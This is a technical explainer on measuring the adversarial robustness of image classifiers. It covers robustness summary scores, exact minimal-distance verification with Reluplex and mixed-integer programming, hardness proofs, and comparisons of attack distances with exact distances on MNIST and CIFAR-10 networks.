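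Dividing by the frontier's mean makes the score depend on the set of models. Suppose we add a model that is worse on average than both A and B, with a distance of 3 on the first input and zero on the other nine. The frontier's mean would rise from 0.91 to 1.21, and A would drop from 62% to 46% and B from 92% to 69%. The order of A and B can't change, since both scores have the same divisor. Scionis and colleagues fix and publish their set of models so that later scores refer to the same frontier.

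The gap between the frontier and the best single model depends on how much the models differ in which inputs they are robust on. On CIFAR-10 the top score is 87.7% in ℓ∞ but 72.2% in ℓ0. Bosman and colleagues measured something similar by comparing the order of robustness of the same MNIST images across 12 networks. On test images, the rank correlation between pairs of networks averaged 0.39 and ranged from 0.13 to 0.72, where 1 means identical orders.

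Ranking models by DOI can reverse their order at the reference budget. At that budget in ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, the model from Wang and colleagues leads the one from Maini and colleagues by 12 points, but its DOI is lower, at 59.5% against 60.4%. For the ImageNet pair whose curves cross in ℓ∞, a lead of almost nine points shrinks to 0.9 points in DOI. In both pairs, the DOIs are nearly equal although the curves have quite different shapes. Scionis and colleagues make the same point about the area under the curve, and advise choosing between two models partly by which part of the curve matters for the intended use.

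The scores also depend on the attacks. An attack distance is an upper bound on the true distance, but the ratio of two upper bounds can be higher or lower than the true ratio. Scionis and colleagues measure an attack's computation in queries, each a forward or backward pass through the model. When they raised the limit for each input from 4,000 to 12,000 queries, the ℓ0 DOI of the model from Maini and colleagues rose from 60.8% to 64.6%, while the ℓ0 DOI of a model from Zhong and colleagues fell from 60.3% to 56.8%. In the other three norms, no score moved by more than about 1.5 points.

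### What shape do the distances follow?

If the distances followed a known distribution, a few measurements would be enough to estimate every summary. Bosman and colleagues tested whether they do on 12 fully connected MNIST networks with standard training. For each network, they took the first 100 training images and the first 100 test images and dropped the misclassified ones. For each remaining image, they searched 200 ℓ∞ budgets from 0.001 to 0.399 for the largest one that the verifier could prove safe, which they call the critical ε.

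For 11 of the 12 networks, the distances were compatible with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the distances follow a bell curve. This distribution has a long tail of large distances, so its mean exceeds its median. By the log-normal formula, the mean is 13% above the median for one network with a mean of 0.072 and a standard deviation of 0.038, and 24% above it for the least robust network, which has a mean of 0.030 and a standard deviation of 0.022.

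The evidence for this shape is weaker than the count of 11 suggests. Bosman and colleagues used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the observed cumulative curve and the proposed one. With about 100 images, the test can miss moderate departures from the proposed curve. When they repeated the test on five of the networks with 400 other images, the log-normal fit failed. They attribute the failure to how the test behaves on large samples of rounded values. Rounding can cause rejections, but so could a distribution that is only roughly log-normal.

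Liu, Miné and colleagues (2020), in *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Local Robustness Verification*, reported instead that the distances of correctly classified inputs often follow a normal distribution, which is symmetric. According to Bosman and colleagues, that finding held for some of the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks studied and used approximate distances from an incomplete verifier. Both observations could be correct for the networks they cover.

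Neither shape seems to hold in general. Bosman and colleagues retrained two of their MNIST networks with two kinds of adversarial training, and the test rejected the log-normal distribution for all four resulting networks on test images. It also rejected it for five of the six convolutional MNIST networks, including the two with standard training. For the convolutional networks, however, the verifier failed to resolve budgets near the boundary for at least 73% of the test images, so the test used lower bounds instead of the distances themselves. On CIFAR-10, the verifier could not resolve any budget for 19% to 62% of the images, depending on the network. The log-normal shape is thus best supported for small networks with standard training, which robustness leaderboards don't rank.

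A pooled distribution can also hide differences between groups of inputs. Bosman, Münz and colleagues found that on MNIST the distributions differ significantly between digits in most cases.

### Conventions that change the numbers

The definition used here gives misclassified inputs a distance of zero, while Bosman and colleagues drop them. A and B both have a median of 0.65, but dropping the one misclassified input from each raises the medians to 0.7 and 0.9. The mean over all inputs equals the mean over correctly classified inputs multiplied by the accuracy. For example, the least accurate MNIST network of Bosman and colleagues has a mean of 0.027 over the 76 test images it classifies correctly, which becomes 0.021 over all 100. If errors are dropped, a network's mean can rise when it makes more of them. If A also misclassified the input whose distance is 0.2, its mean over all inputs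 would fall from 0.56 to 0.54, but its mean over correctly classified inputs would rise from 0.62 to 0.68. Counting errors as zero avoids this, and reporting the accuracy as well lets readers convert between the two means.

**Failed attacks.** A failed attack gives no upper bound on the input's minimal distance. Leaving the input out biases the summary downwards, because attacks fail more often on robust inputs. Without its three most robust inputs, A's mean would drop from 0.56 to 0.44. Recording the distance as infinite keeps the median usable if fewer than half of the attacks fail, but it makes the mean infinite and leaves the DOI undefined. An evaluator can instead measure the area under the curve only up to a stated budget that every attack run reached. Evaluators should report the number of failures whichever method they use. Bosman and colleagues do the equivalent for verification.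 When the verifier runs out of time, they record the largest budget it proved safe. They also report the share of unresolved cases and the average gap between that budget and the smallest one with a known adversarial example.

Ordinary image files store each brightness as one of 256 levels, spaced 1/255 (about 0.004) apart. If an attacker has to submit such a file, every ℓ∞ distance is a whole number of steps, so a computed distance of 1.5/255 means the attacker needs at least 2/255. Rounding can matter more in ℓ2. A CIFAR-10 image contains 3,072 numbers, and a perturbation of size 0.1 spread evenly over them changes each by less than half a step, so rounding to the nearest level removes it completely. Searching over a grid of budgets rounds the distance in a different way. For CIFAR-10, Bosman and colleagues tested only budgets that were multiples of 1/255, though the verifier covered every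 fractional change within each budget. A true distance of 1.5/255 is therefore rounded down to 1/255.

**Sampling error.** A randomly drawn input has a 50% chance of having a distance below the true median. With ten inputs, the chance that at most one or at least nine fall below it is 22/1,024, or about 2%, so the true median lies between the second and ninth smallest distances with about 98% confidence. That range is 0.2 to 0.8 for A and 0.1 to 1.8 for B, so ten inputs give very little information about the median. With 100 inputs, the formula that Kielhöfer and colleagues use gives a 95% interval from the 41st to the 61st smallest distance. For the 5% margin, the interval is from the 2nd to the 11th.

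Kielhöfer and colleagues also tested how many inputs a comparison needs by drawing repeated samples from up to 1,000 verified distances on three MNIST networks. They needed at least 200 inputs to reliably identify the network with the larger 5% margin, or about 100 if they assumed the distances were log-normal. With fewer than 20 inputs and no assumed distribution, the method often ranked one of two equally robust networks above the other. Using the smaller sample is safe only where the distances are log-normal, which is doubtful for adversarially trained networks.

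**Norms and image sizes.** Changing every number in an image by 0.01 gives an ℓ∞ distance of 0.01 whatever the image's size. The ℓ2 distance of the same change grows with the image, from 0.28 on MNIST to 0.55 on CIFAR-10 and 3.9 on a 224 by 224 pixel colour photograph, a common input size for ImageNet models. A larger mean ℓ2 distance on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10 therefore doesn't show that a model is more robust. As McCoppin and colleagues describe it, ARA divides the ℓ2 distance by the square root of the number of changed pixels. This makes distances comparable across image sizes, but blackening one white pixel gets the same score as blackening a thousand.

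DOI scores can't be compared across norms, even though they have no units, because each norm has its own frontier. The model from Gowal and colleagues ranks first of the 20 CIFAR-10 models in ℓ∞ and 16th in ℓ2, while one that Jiang and colleagues trained against ℓ1 perturbations ranks third in ℓ2 and 16th in ℓ∞. Averaging a model's scores over several norms would require deciding how much each kind of attack matters.

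## How is the exact minimal distance computed?

The distances that attacks find are only upper bounds on the minimal distance, so any summary of them includes the attacks' errors. On small networks, a complete verifier can compute the minimal distance to within a small numerical tolerance. The methods below rely on the fact that ReLU networks, a very common type of neural network, consist of linear pieces.

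### Linear pieces

A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is the function ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). Each hidden unit of a ReLU network computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant, and applies a ReLU to the result, z. The unit is on when z is positive and off when z is negative. The last layer computes the logits without a ReLU.

The activation pattern of an input is the list of units that are on. Among inputs with the same pattern, each ReLU either always copies z or always outputs 0, so the logits are linear functions of the pixels. These inputs form a region with flat sides, because each unit adds one linear inequality, z ≥ 0 or z ≤ 0. Finding the nearest error within one region is routine. For ℓ1 and ℓ∞ it is a linear program, which minimises a linear quantity under linear constraints. For ℓ2 the quantity minimised is quadratic. The minimal distance is the smallest distance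 found over all patterns and all wrong classes.

A network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ activation patterns, which is more than a billion for 30 units, so an exact method has to rule out most patterns without solving each one.

A network with one input x and two ReLUs is small enough to solve by hand. Let its score be

s(x) = 1.1 − 0.5 · ReLU(x + 0.2) − 1.1 · ReLU(−x − 0.2),

and suppose that the classifier is right while s is positive and wrong once s reaches 0. The input is x = 0, where the score is 1.0, and x can take any value. The two ReLUs have four patterns on paper:

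| First ReLU | Second ReLU | Inputs with this pattern | Score | Score reaches 0 at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | off | x above −0.2 | 1.0 − 0.5x | x = 2.0 |
| off | on | x below −0.2 | 1.32 + 1.1x | x = −1.2 |
| off | off | x = −0.2 only | 1.1 | never |
| on | on | none | – | – |

The nearest error is at −1.2, so the minimal adversarial distance is 1.2. This distance is the same in ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ because there is only one input variable. At x = 0, the linear formula gives 2.0, the score of 1.0 divided by the slope of 0.5. That is correct for the piece that contains x = 0, but the nearest error is in the other piece.

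### Reluplex and binary search

Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, found exact distances with Reluplex, a complete verifier that extends the simplex method for linear programs. Reluplex checks whether any input within distance δ of x receives a different label. It takes the network and the distance limit as linear equations and ReLU constraints. It splits a ReLU into on and off cases only when necessary, which avoids checking every on/off combination.

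A binary search turns these answers into a distance:

1. Set the lower end of an interval to 0 and the upper end to the distance of an adversarial example from the Carlini–Wagner attack.
2. Run Reluplex with δ at the midpoint.
3. If it returns an adversarial example, lower the upper end to that example's distance. If it proves that there is none, raise the lower end to the midpoint.
4. Repeat until the interval is narrower than 0.001, then return the upper end and its adversarial example.

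For the one-input network, an attack distance of 2.0 gives a starting interval from 0 to 2. Reluplex would find no error within 1.0, an error within 1.5, another within 1.25 and none within 1.125. The minimal distance must then lie between 1.125 and 1.25.

Each query at least halves the interval. In the ℓ∞ runs that finished on an ordinary MNIST network, the average starting distance was 0.042. Five halvings leave an interval of 0.0013 and six leave 0.0007, so about six queries are enough to get below the stopping width of 0.001. The average final distance in these runs was 0.038, so this width allows an error of up to about 2.6% of the distance. Starting from an attack's result saves queries, each of which can take a long time.

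Reluplex originally supported only ℓ∞. To measure ℓ1, Carlini and colleagues wrote absolute values as ReLUs:

|v| = ReLU(2v) − v.

For v = 3 this gives 6 − 3 = 3, and for v = −3 it gives 0 + 3 = 3. Adding up the absolute changes requires one extra ReLU for each of the 784 pixels of an MNIST image. The network had fewer than 100 hidden units, so most of the ReLUs in the problem came from the norm. Distances are also larger in ℓ1, so the search needs more halvings. It takes 13 halvings from a starting distance of 6.44, the average for the finished ℓ1 runs on an adversarially trained network.

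They tried ten images with nine target classes each, or 90 runs for each combination of network and norm. On the ordinary network, Reluplex finished 38 runs in ℓ∞ and only 6 in ℓ1. On the adversarially trained network, it finished 81 in ℓ∞ and 64 in ℓ1. For an unfinished run, the smallest adversarial distance found is only an upper bound on the true minimum. On the ordinary network in ℓ∞, the finished runs had an average starting distance of 0.042, compared with 0.063 for all 90 runs, so the exact results mostly cover the less robust cases.

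### Mixed-integer programming

Tjeng and colleagues minimise the distance directly instead of asking a series of yes-or-no questions. They write the network as a mixed-integer program, which is an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Suppose that a ReLU's input z always lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. Its output y and a variable a, which must be 0 or 1, then satisfy four constraints:

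- y ≥ z
- y ≥ 0
- y ≤ z − l(1 − a)
- y ≤ u · a

If a = 0, the second and fourth constraints force y to be 0, and the first then requires z to be at most 0, so the unit is off. If a = 1, the first and third force y to equal z, and the second requires z to be at least 0, so the unit is on. The constraints therefore describe the ReLU exactly. A choice of 0 or 1 for every unit is called an activation pattern. Similar variables, one per class, select the class with the highest logit, which must be a wrong class.

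The quantity to minimise depends on the norm. If x is the original image and x′ the altered one:

- For ℓ∞, minimise a single number t that is at least x′ⱼ − xⱼ and at least xⱼ − x′ⱼ for every pixel j.
- For ℓ1, give each pixel its own number tⱼ with the same two constraints, and minimise the sum of these numbers.
- For ℓ2, minimise the sum of (x′ⱼ − xⱼ)². This is quadratic, so it needs a solver for mixed-integer quadratic programs.

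None of these objectives adds a whole-number variable, so the ℓ1 distance doesn't need the 784 extra on-or-off choices that Reluplex has to handle.

The solver uses branch and bound. It lets every a take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the ℓ1 or ℓ∞ problem into an ordinary linear program. This relaxed problem allows every solution of the real one, so its minimum is a lower bound on the distance. If some a comes out as a fraction, the solver creates two branches, one with a = 0 and one with a = 1, and solves each. A solution in which every a is 0 or 1 is a real adversarial example and gives an upper bound. The solver drops any branch whose lower bound exceeds the best upper bound, and it finishes when the two bounds meet.

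In the one-input network, the known error at 2.0 restricts the search to x between −2 and 2. The first ReLU's input then lies between −1.8 and 2.2, and the second's between −2.2 and 1.8. At x = 0 the true outputs are 0.2 and 0, but the relaxed constraints allow outputs as large as 1.1 and 0.9. The score could then be −0.44, so the relaxed problem has an error at distance 0, which makes its lower bound useless. Splitting on the first ReLU solves the problem. If it is on, x is at least −0.2, the second ReLU is off throughout, and the nearest error is at 2.0. If it is off, x is at most −0.2, the second ReLU can be off only at −0.2, and the nearest error is at −1.2.

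### Stable units and tighter bounds

The split also settled the second ReLU, because its input could have only one sign in each half. Tjeng and colleagues call such a unit stable. If l is at least 0, the unit always copies its input, and if u is at most 0, it always outputs 0. Neither case needs a whole-number variable, so good values for l and u can shrink the search before it begins.

Interval arithmetic is the quickest way to get these bounds. To find the smallest possible weighted sum, it multiplies each positive weight by the lowest value of its input and each negative weight by the highest. In the first layer under ℓ∞, the result is exact because the pixels can vary independently. In deeper layers, the bounds can be too loose. For the one-input network with x between −2 and 2, interval arithmetic sets both ReLUs to their maximum outputs and gives a lowest score of −1.98. No single x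 produces both maxima, and the true lowest score is −0.88.

Linear programming gives tighter bounds than interval arithmetic because it takes account of the earlier layers, but it is slower. Tjeng and colleagues therefore begin with interval arithmetic and use linear programming only for units that might still be either on or off. Once a unit is known to be always on or always off, a tighter bound on its input wouldn't simplify the problem further.

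They measured the effect of each shortcut on an MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs, using the simpler task of deciding whether an error exists within 0.1 in ℓ∞:

| Version of the verifier | Average time per image |
|---|---|
| Full method | 3.5 seconds |
| Linear programming for every bound | 7.8 seconds |
| Bounds computed over all valid images | 58 seconds |
| Same limit M on both sides of zero | 4,598 seconds |

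The third version ignores the budget when it computes l and u, and its time excludes about an hour of preparation shared by all images. The last version replaces l and u with −M and M, where M is the larger of their absolute values.

Verification time depends more on the number of unstable units than on the size of the network. The network in this test had on average 121 units that the verifier could not prove stable, and verification took 3.5 seconds on average. A second network with the same architecture but a different kind of robust training averaged 546 such units and 136 seconds. Training for robustness tends to make more units stable around each image, which may also explain why Reluplex finished more often on the adversarially trained network.

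Tjeng and colleagues report that their verifier finds minimal ℓ∞ distances two to three orders of magnitude faster than Reluplex on small MNIST networks. They took the Reluplex times from an earlier paper instead of running it themselves, so hardware differences may explain part of the speedup, but are unlikely to explain a factor of 100 or more. The comparison covers only ℓ∞ because the earlier paper gave no Reluplex times for other norms.

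### Hardness

Complexity theory gives stronger evidence that the problem is hard than the large number of patterns does, since a clever method might avoid searching them. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) proves that deciding whether a ReLU classifier has an adversarial example within ε of a given input is NP-complete. Running the network on a proposed adversarial example is a quick way to check it. But a method that could always quickly decide whether one exists could also be used to quickly solve every other problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, a conjecture known as P ≠ NP.

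The theorem covers targeted and untargeted attacks and every ℓp norm with p greater than 0, including ℓ∞. It assumes inputs of a fixed size and precision, as in ordinary image files. Proving that no adversarial example exists is coNP-complete. There may therefore be no short proof that a classifier is robust, although one adversarial example is enough to refute the claim.

The proof works because ReLU networks can compute logical formulas. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, "not p" is 1 − p, and "p or q or r" is 1 − ReLU(1 − p − q − r). To check that n conditions all hold, a network can add up their values and compute ReLU(sum − n + 1), which is 1 only if every condition is true. Finding an input that changes the output from 0 to 1 then means finding values that satisfy the formula. When each condition joins three terms with "or", this problem is called 3SAT, a standard example of an NP-complete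 problem.

For ℓ1, even a good approximation to the minimal distance can be hard to compute. In *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) show that unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the minimal ℓ1 distance of a ReLU network with n neurons to within a factor of (1 − o(1)) ln n. A polynomial-time algorithm is one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. An approximation with factor α is a certified radius that is always at least the true distance divided by α. The term o(1) shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the factor approaches ln n.

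For 10,000 neurons, ln n is about 9.2, but the theorem describes growth with n and doesn't rule out a particular factor for a network of a particular size. The theorem also limits attacks, because if a fast attack always came within a factor α of the minimum, dividing its distance by α would give a certified radius with the same guarantee.

The proof uses the set-cover problem, which is to find the fewest sets that together contain every element of a list. The network has one input per set, and all inputs start at 0. Raising an input almost to 1 selects its set, and the output becomes positive only when the selected sets cover every element. With d sets, each selected input must exceed 1 − 1/d, so the minimal ℓ1 distance is the size of the smallest cover times 1 − 1/d. For the elements 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the sets {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {3, 4}, the smallest cover has two sets and the distance is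 2 × 2/3, or about 1.33. A good estimate of the distance would give a good estimate of the smallest cover's size, which earlier work had shown to be hard to approximate.

The theorem concerns guarantees that hold for every ReLU network with real-valued inputs, and it doesn't cover ℓ2 or ℓ∞. The constant in its bound is less certain than the logarithmic growth. In the proof, n is the number of elements to cover, but the network needs additional neurons to represent the sets and compute maxima and minima. If the total number of neurons grows as a power of n, its logarithm is a multiple of ln n, which could change the constant when the bound is stated in terms of neurons.

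Weng and colleagues add a result under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that 3SAT takes exponential time in the worst case and is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. If the hypothesis is true, then for some fixed c between 0 and 1, no algorithm can achieve the approximation in 2^(o(nᶜ)) time, which includes many running times slower than polynomial.

None of these results shows that a particular trained network is hard to verify. The proofs construct networks that encode logical formulas or covering problems, and Marro and Lombardi note that these networks were chosen without regard to how likely they are in practice. For the 4,804-ReLU network at a budget of 0.1, the solver settled more than 95% of images without splitting on any variable. Some restricted types of classifier have exact polynomial-time methods. Attacks can still come very close to the minimum on ordinary networks,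 since the theorems exclude only a guarantee that covers every case.

### How large a network can be

For their largest networks, verification papers usually report whether an adversarial example exists within one budget, which is much easier to determine than the minimal distance. The largest network that Tjeng and colleagues tested had 107,496 ReLUs and classified CIFAR-10 images. At an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the solver ran out of time on only 0.31% of the test images. But the network misclassified 72.9% of the images without any attack, and those needed no search, so the unresolved cases were about 1.1% of the images it classified correctly. The verifier could handle so many ReLUs because it proved, on average, more than 98% of them stable.

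Marro and Lombardi computed distances instead, on far smaller networks. They ran MIPVerify, the program from Tjeng and colleagues, on networks with roughly 2,000 to 80,000 parameters (weights and constants). They used about 2,250 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, with nine networks per dataset. Everything, including the attacks and test runs, took about 45,000 core-hours (hours of work by one processor core), or roughly 1.1 for each pair of image and network. Even so, the solver didn't reach the optimum for 11.95% of the MNIST examples and 16.30% of the CIFAR-10 examples. The restriction to small networks also lowered accuracy. With standard training, the CIFAR-10 networks classified only 48% to 56% of unaltered images correctly.

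Newer verifiers have made branch and bound much faster. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2025 edition of an annual verifier competition, replaces each unstable ReLU with a linear upper and lower bound and carries these through the network to bound the final scores. This avoids solving a full linear program for every branch, and a graphics processor can do it for many branches at once. The program tightens the bounds by gradient ascent. If they are still inconclusive, it splits the problem into cases, for example with a ReLU on or off, and includes that choice in the next round of bounds. It also adds constraints that remove impossible combinations, and for smaller networks it can use mixed-integer programming.

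*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest with 25 sets of problems, some of them unrelated to images. NeuralSAT came second and PyRAT third. The largest network was VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters. Some of its problems allowed changes to a single pixel, and others to all 150,528 input values. The CIFAR-100 networks had 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters. The organisers set problems on networks of these sizes, but the programs may not have been able to solve them all. The next VNN-COMP was scheduled for July 2026, so the 2025 ranking may already be out of date.

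Each problem in the competition consists of a network, a property to check and a time limit. For robustness, the property fixes the budget in advance. For example, one set contains small vision transformers for CIFAR-10, with a budget of 1/255 and a limit of 100 seconds per image. A correct answer shows whether the minimal distance is above or below 1/255, but not its exact value.

The time needed for one such decision doesn't reliably predict the time needed for a full search over budgets. At budgets well below the minimal distance, even loose bounds can prove that no error exists, and at budgets well above it, an attack often finds an error at once. Near the minimal distance, the verifier needs very tight bounds or an adversarial example from a tiny region, and most of an exact search's queries must fall there. If one of these queries runs out of time, the search gives an interval instead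 of a distance, as on the convolutional MNIST networks of Bosman and colleagues.

### Tolerances and rounding

An "exact" distance is exact only up to a tolerance. Marro and Lombardi accepted a distance when the solver's upper and lower bounds agreed to within 0.00001, far finer than the 0.001 used in the Reluplex search. They dropped examples that missed this standard and images on which the solver crashed for at least one network. This keeps imprecise distances out of the reference data, but the remaining examples may be easier to solve than average.

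Solvers also allow small violations of the constraints, which can matter when l and u are large. For example, if a solver accepts a = 0.00001 as zero and u is 1,000, the constraint y ≤ u · a lets a unit that should be off output 0.01. Tight bounds reduce this problem as well as the search time.

Very small weights can cause numerical problems too, because they widen the range of numbers the solver must handle. Tjeng and colleagues set the smallest 80% of the first layer's weights and the smallest 25% of the second's to zero in one of their MNIST networks, then rescaled the others. The share of images on which the solver ran out of time fell from 16.5% to 3.2%, while the error on unaltered images rose only from 4.18% to 4.22%. However, these results apply to the simplified network, whose minimal distances can differ from the original's.

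Another source of error is rounding in the network's arithmetic. A proof usually treats the weights and pixels as exact real numbers, but a computer rounds after each operation, and different software can round differently. When two logits are almost equal, rounding can decide which is higher. In the 2025 competition, some programs reported outputs for their counterexamples that differed from those of the standard software. The organisers discarded the reported outputs and reran the networks on the submitted inputs.

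An adversarial example can be checked in this way because it is a single input, but a proof of robustness covers infinitely many inputs. Kaulen and colleagues therefore had no general way to tell whether a claimed proof was right. When programs disagreed, a claim that an error existed counted as correct only if the program supplied a valid counterexample. A wrong answer lost a program 150 points, while a right one earned 10, but the organisers could detect a false proof only if some program found a counterexample to it. PyRAT's creators say that its bounds account for floating-point rounding, which removes that source of false proofs.

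The upper bound on a reported minimal distance is therefore easier to trust than the lower bound, which depends on the verifier's code, tolerances and handling of rounding.

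## How close do attacks come to the exact distance on small networks?

Exact distances on small networks show how far attacks overshoot. An attack's overestimate is the percentage by which the distance it finds exceeds the exact distance. For example, an attack that finds a distance of 0.33 when the minimum is 0.30 has an overestimate of 10%.

In ℓ∞, a 2017 Reluplex study by Carlini and colleagues found that the Carlini–Wagner attack overestimated the exact distance by about 13% on average. Marro and Lombardi found in 2023 that the best result from seven attacks was only 2% to 4% above the exact distance. But when Tjeng and colleagues compared attacks with exact results at fixed perturbation budgets, PGD's estimate of a network's accuracy was off by almost ten percentage points in the worst case.

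### The Carlini–Wagner attack on ten digits

Carlini and colleagues attacked ten MNIST images towards all nine wrong classes, on an ordinary network with about 20,000 weights and 97% accuracy and on an adversarially trained copy. These are the averages over the runs that Reluplex finished:

| Network and norm | Runs finished | Attack distance | Exact distance | Mean reduction per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
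| Ordinary, ℓ∞ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ∞ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Ordinary, ℓ1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

Carlini and colleagues disregard the 34.9% figure because only six runs finished. The reductions appear to be percentages of the attack distance. If the minimum distance is 11.6% below the attack distance, the attack overestimates the minimum by about 13%, which is consistent with the paper's conclusion that the attack is within 6.6% to 13% of the optimum.

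The last column averages the percentage improvements of single runs, which differs from the percentage change in the average distance. In the bottom row, the average distance fell by only 1.2%, while the average run improved by 6.3%. The attack must therefore have overshot by the largest percentage where the distance was short. The error in a model's mean ℓ1 distance would be about 1%, but the error for a typical image would be several times that.

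Individual runs could be much worse. In many, the minimum was 30% or 40% below the best distance the attack found, which means the attack overestimated it by 43% or 67%. Bad results also clustered by image. For an image of a 9 on the adversarially trained network, the exact ℓ∞ distances were 21% to 47% shorter than the attack's, depending on the target. Carlini and colleagues attribute this to gradient descent settling in a local minimum. Because an image that is hard for one target tends to be hard for others, the 90 runs provide less information than runs on 90 different images would.

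The exact distances also allowed a test of adversarial training. In the 35 ℓ∞ runs that Reluplex finished on both networks, adversarial training raised the average minimal distance from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. No future attack can overturn that result, since these distances are proven minimums. In seven of the 35 runs, however, adversarial training shortened the minimal distance, by 12.8% on average.

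The attack alone would have given almost the same factor, 4.3, since its average distance on those 35 runs rose from 0.042 to 0.18. It overshot by similar proportions on both networks, so most of the error cancelled in the ratio. A comparison between two models can thus be more accurate than either model's distances, as long as the attack overshoots by about the same proportion on both.

The selection of runs had a larger effect. Over all 90 runs, the average attack distance rose from 0.063 to 0.219, a factor of only 3.5. On the ordinary network, Reluplex mostly finished the runs with short distances, which had more room to increase. The 4.2-fold gain is correct for the 35 runs but probably overstates the gain for the other 55.

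### Seven attacks on 18 networks

Marro and Lombardi made a much larger comparison, using over 2,200 images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10. For each dataset, they used nine small networks, which combined three architectures with three kinds of training: standard training, adversarial training with PGD, and adversarial training that also prunes the network and encourages stable ReLUs.

They ran seven attacks on every image in ℓ∞ and kept the nearest adversarial example that any of them found. Three of the seven were DeepFool, Carlini–Wagner and PGD. The other four were:

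- BIM (the basic iterative method), which takes repeated gradient steps like PGD but starts from the original image;
- the Brendel–Bethge attack, which starts from a heavily altered image that already fools the network and follows the class boundary back towards the original;
- the fast gradient method, which takes a single gradient step;
- uniform noise, which uses no gradients and simply tries random perturbations.

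For the attacks that need a budget, Marro and Lombardi searched for the smallest one that succeeded. MIPVerify supplied the exact distances.

With the settings that Marro and Lombardi call strong, the mean distances exceeded the exact ones by these percentages, averaged over the nine networks for each dataset:

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| BIM | 10.9% | 20.0% |
| PGD | 11.0% | 19.4% |
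| Carlini–Wagner | 17.5% | 10.7% |
| Brendel–Bethge | 18.5% | 509% |
| DeepFool | 21.6% | 6.1% |
| Fast gradient | 44.4% | 31.8% |
| Uniform noise | 414% | 1,207% |
| Nearest of all seven | 4.09% | 2.21% |

DeepFool was the best single attack on CIFAR-10 but only fifth on MNIST. BIM was the best on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 it found no adversarial example for about 8% of the images, and its 20% figure excludes those failures. Random noise had to be about five times the minimal distance to fool the MNIST networks and 13 times to fool the CIFAR-10 networks, so a model can tolerate a lot of noise and still have adversarial examples close by.

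The Brendel–Bethge attack's accuracy on CIFAR-10 depended heavily on its settings. With 5,000 steps, its overestimate was 509%. Marro and Lombardi also tested a "balanced" group of settings that needed less compute, with 200 steps and a learning rate a hundred times larger, and the overestimate fell to 51%. An evaluator who ran only this attack and assumed that more steps must be better would have reported distances about six times the exact ones.

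The 13% figure from 2017 comes from the one attack that Carlini and colleagues tested, while the 4% figure from 2023 comes from taking the nearest result of several attacks. The 2017 attack was still 17.5% too high on MNIST in the 2023 tests, so the fall from 13% to 4% doesn't show that attacks improved. The comparison also favours the later study because its attacks could use any wrong class, while each 2017 run had a fixed target class. If an attack aims at every class in turn and keeps its shortest distance, it can greatly overestimate the distance to a far class without affecting the result, which rises only if it overestimates the distance to the nearest class.

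More computation hardly improved the pool's results. The balanced settings overestimated the exact distance by 4.65% on MNIST and 2.04% on CIFAR-10, and on CIFAR-10 they did slightly better than the strong settings. The balanced attacks took about eight hours on one desktop computer, or roughly 0.7 seconds for each pair of image and network.

### Differences between networks

The averages combine networks on which the pool was almost exact with one on which it was almost 9% too high. Each entry below gives the strong pool's overestimate, followed by the share of images for which MIPVerify found the exact distance:

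| Architecture | Standard training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with stable ReLUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST A | 1.5% (95%) | 2.5% (99.6%) | 2.1% (82%) |
| MNIST B | 3.4% (75%) | 4.3% (86%) | 4.8% (76%) |
| MNIST C | 4.5% (86%) | 8.8% (97%) | 4.8% (96%) |
| CIFAR-10 A | 1.6% (81%) | 4.4% (83%) | 0.3% (93%) |
| CIFAR-10 B | 1.4% (56%) | 3.2% (59%) | 1.4% (82%) |
| CIFAR-10 C | 2.1% (100%) | 3.1% (100%) | 2.4% (100%) |

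For all six architectures, the pool overestimated the distance more after adversarial training than after standard training. The average overestimate rose from 3.1% to 5.2% on MNIST and from 1.7% to 3.6% on CIFAR-10. Measuring robustness by attack distances therefore slightly exaggerates the benefit of adversarial training. On MNIST C, it would inflate the measured gain by about 4%, so a true doubling of the distance would look like a factor of 2.08. The error could be larger for a defence that hampers attacks more than it lengthens distances, but none of these 18 networks used one.

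Marro and Lombardi also counted how often the pool came within one brightness step (1/255) of the exact distance. It did so for 80% of the MNIST images and 98% of the CIFAR-10 images. On the adversarially trained MNIST C network, the share was only 49%. Coming within one step means less on CIFAR-10, because many distances on those networks are only a few steps long. The fast gradient method came within 1/255 on 69% of the CIFAR-10 images even though it overshot by 32% on average.

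### Correcting a predictable error

Marro and Lombardi point out that an attack whose distances were always 10% too high would be nearly as good as an exact method, because its results could be corrected. To test how consistent the errors were, they fitted a straight line relating the pool's distances to the exact ones. The fit had an average R² of 0.992 on MNIST and 0.997 on CIFAR-10. R² is the share of the variation that the line accounts for, so 1 means a perfect fit.

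A high R² doesn't show that an attack comes close to the exact distance, since an attack that doubled every distance would have an R² of exactly 1. R² also rises with the spread of the distances if the errors stay the same size. At an R² of 0.992, the errors left after fitting the line have a standard deviation about 9% as large as that of the distances. On one of the small MNIST networks that Bosman and colleagues verified, the standard deviation of the distances was about half their mean. With that spread, correcting the attack's distances with the fitted line would remove the average overshoot but leave a typical error of about 5% of the mean distance on individual images.

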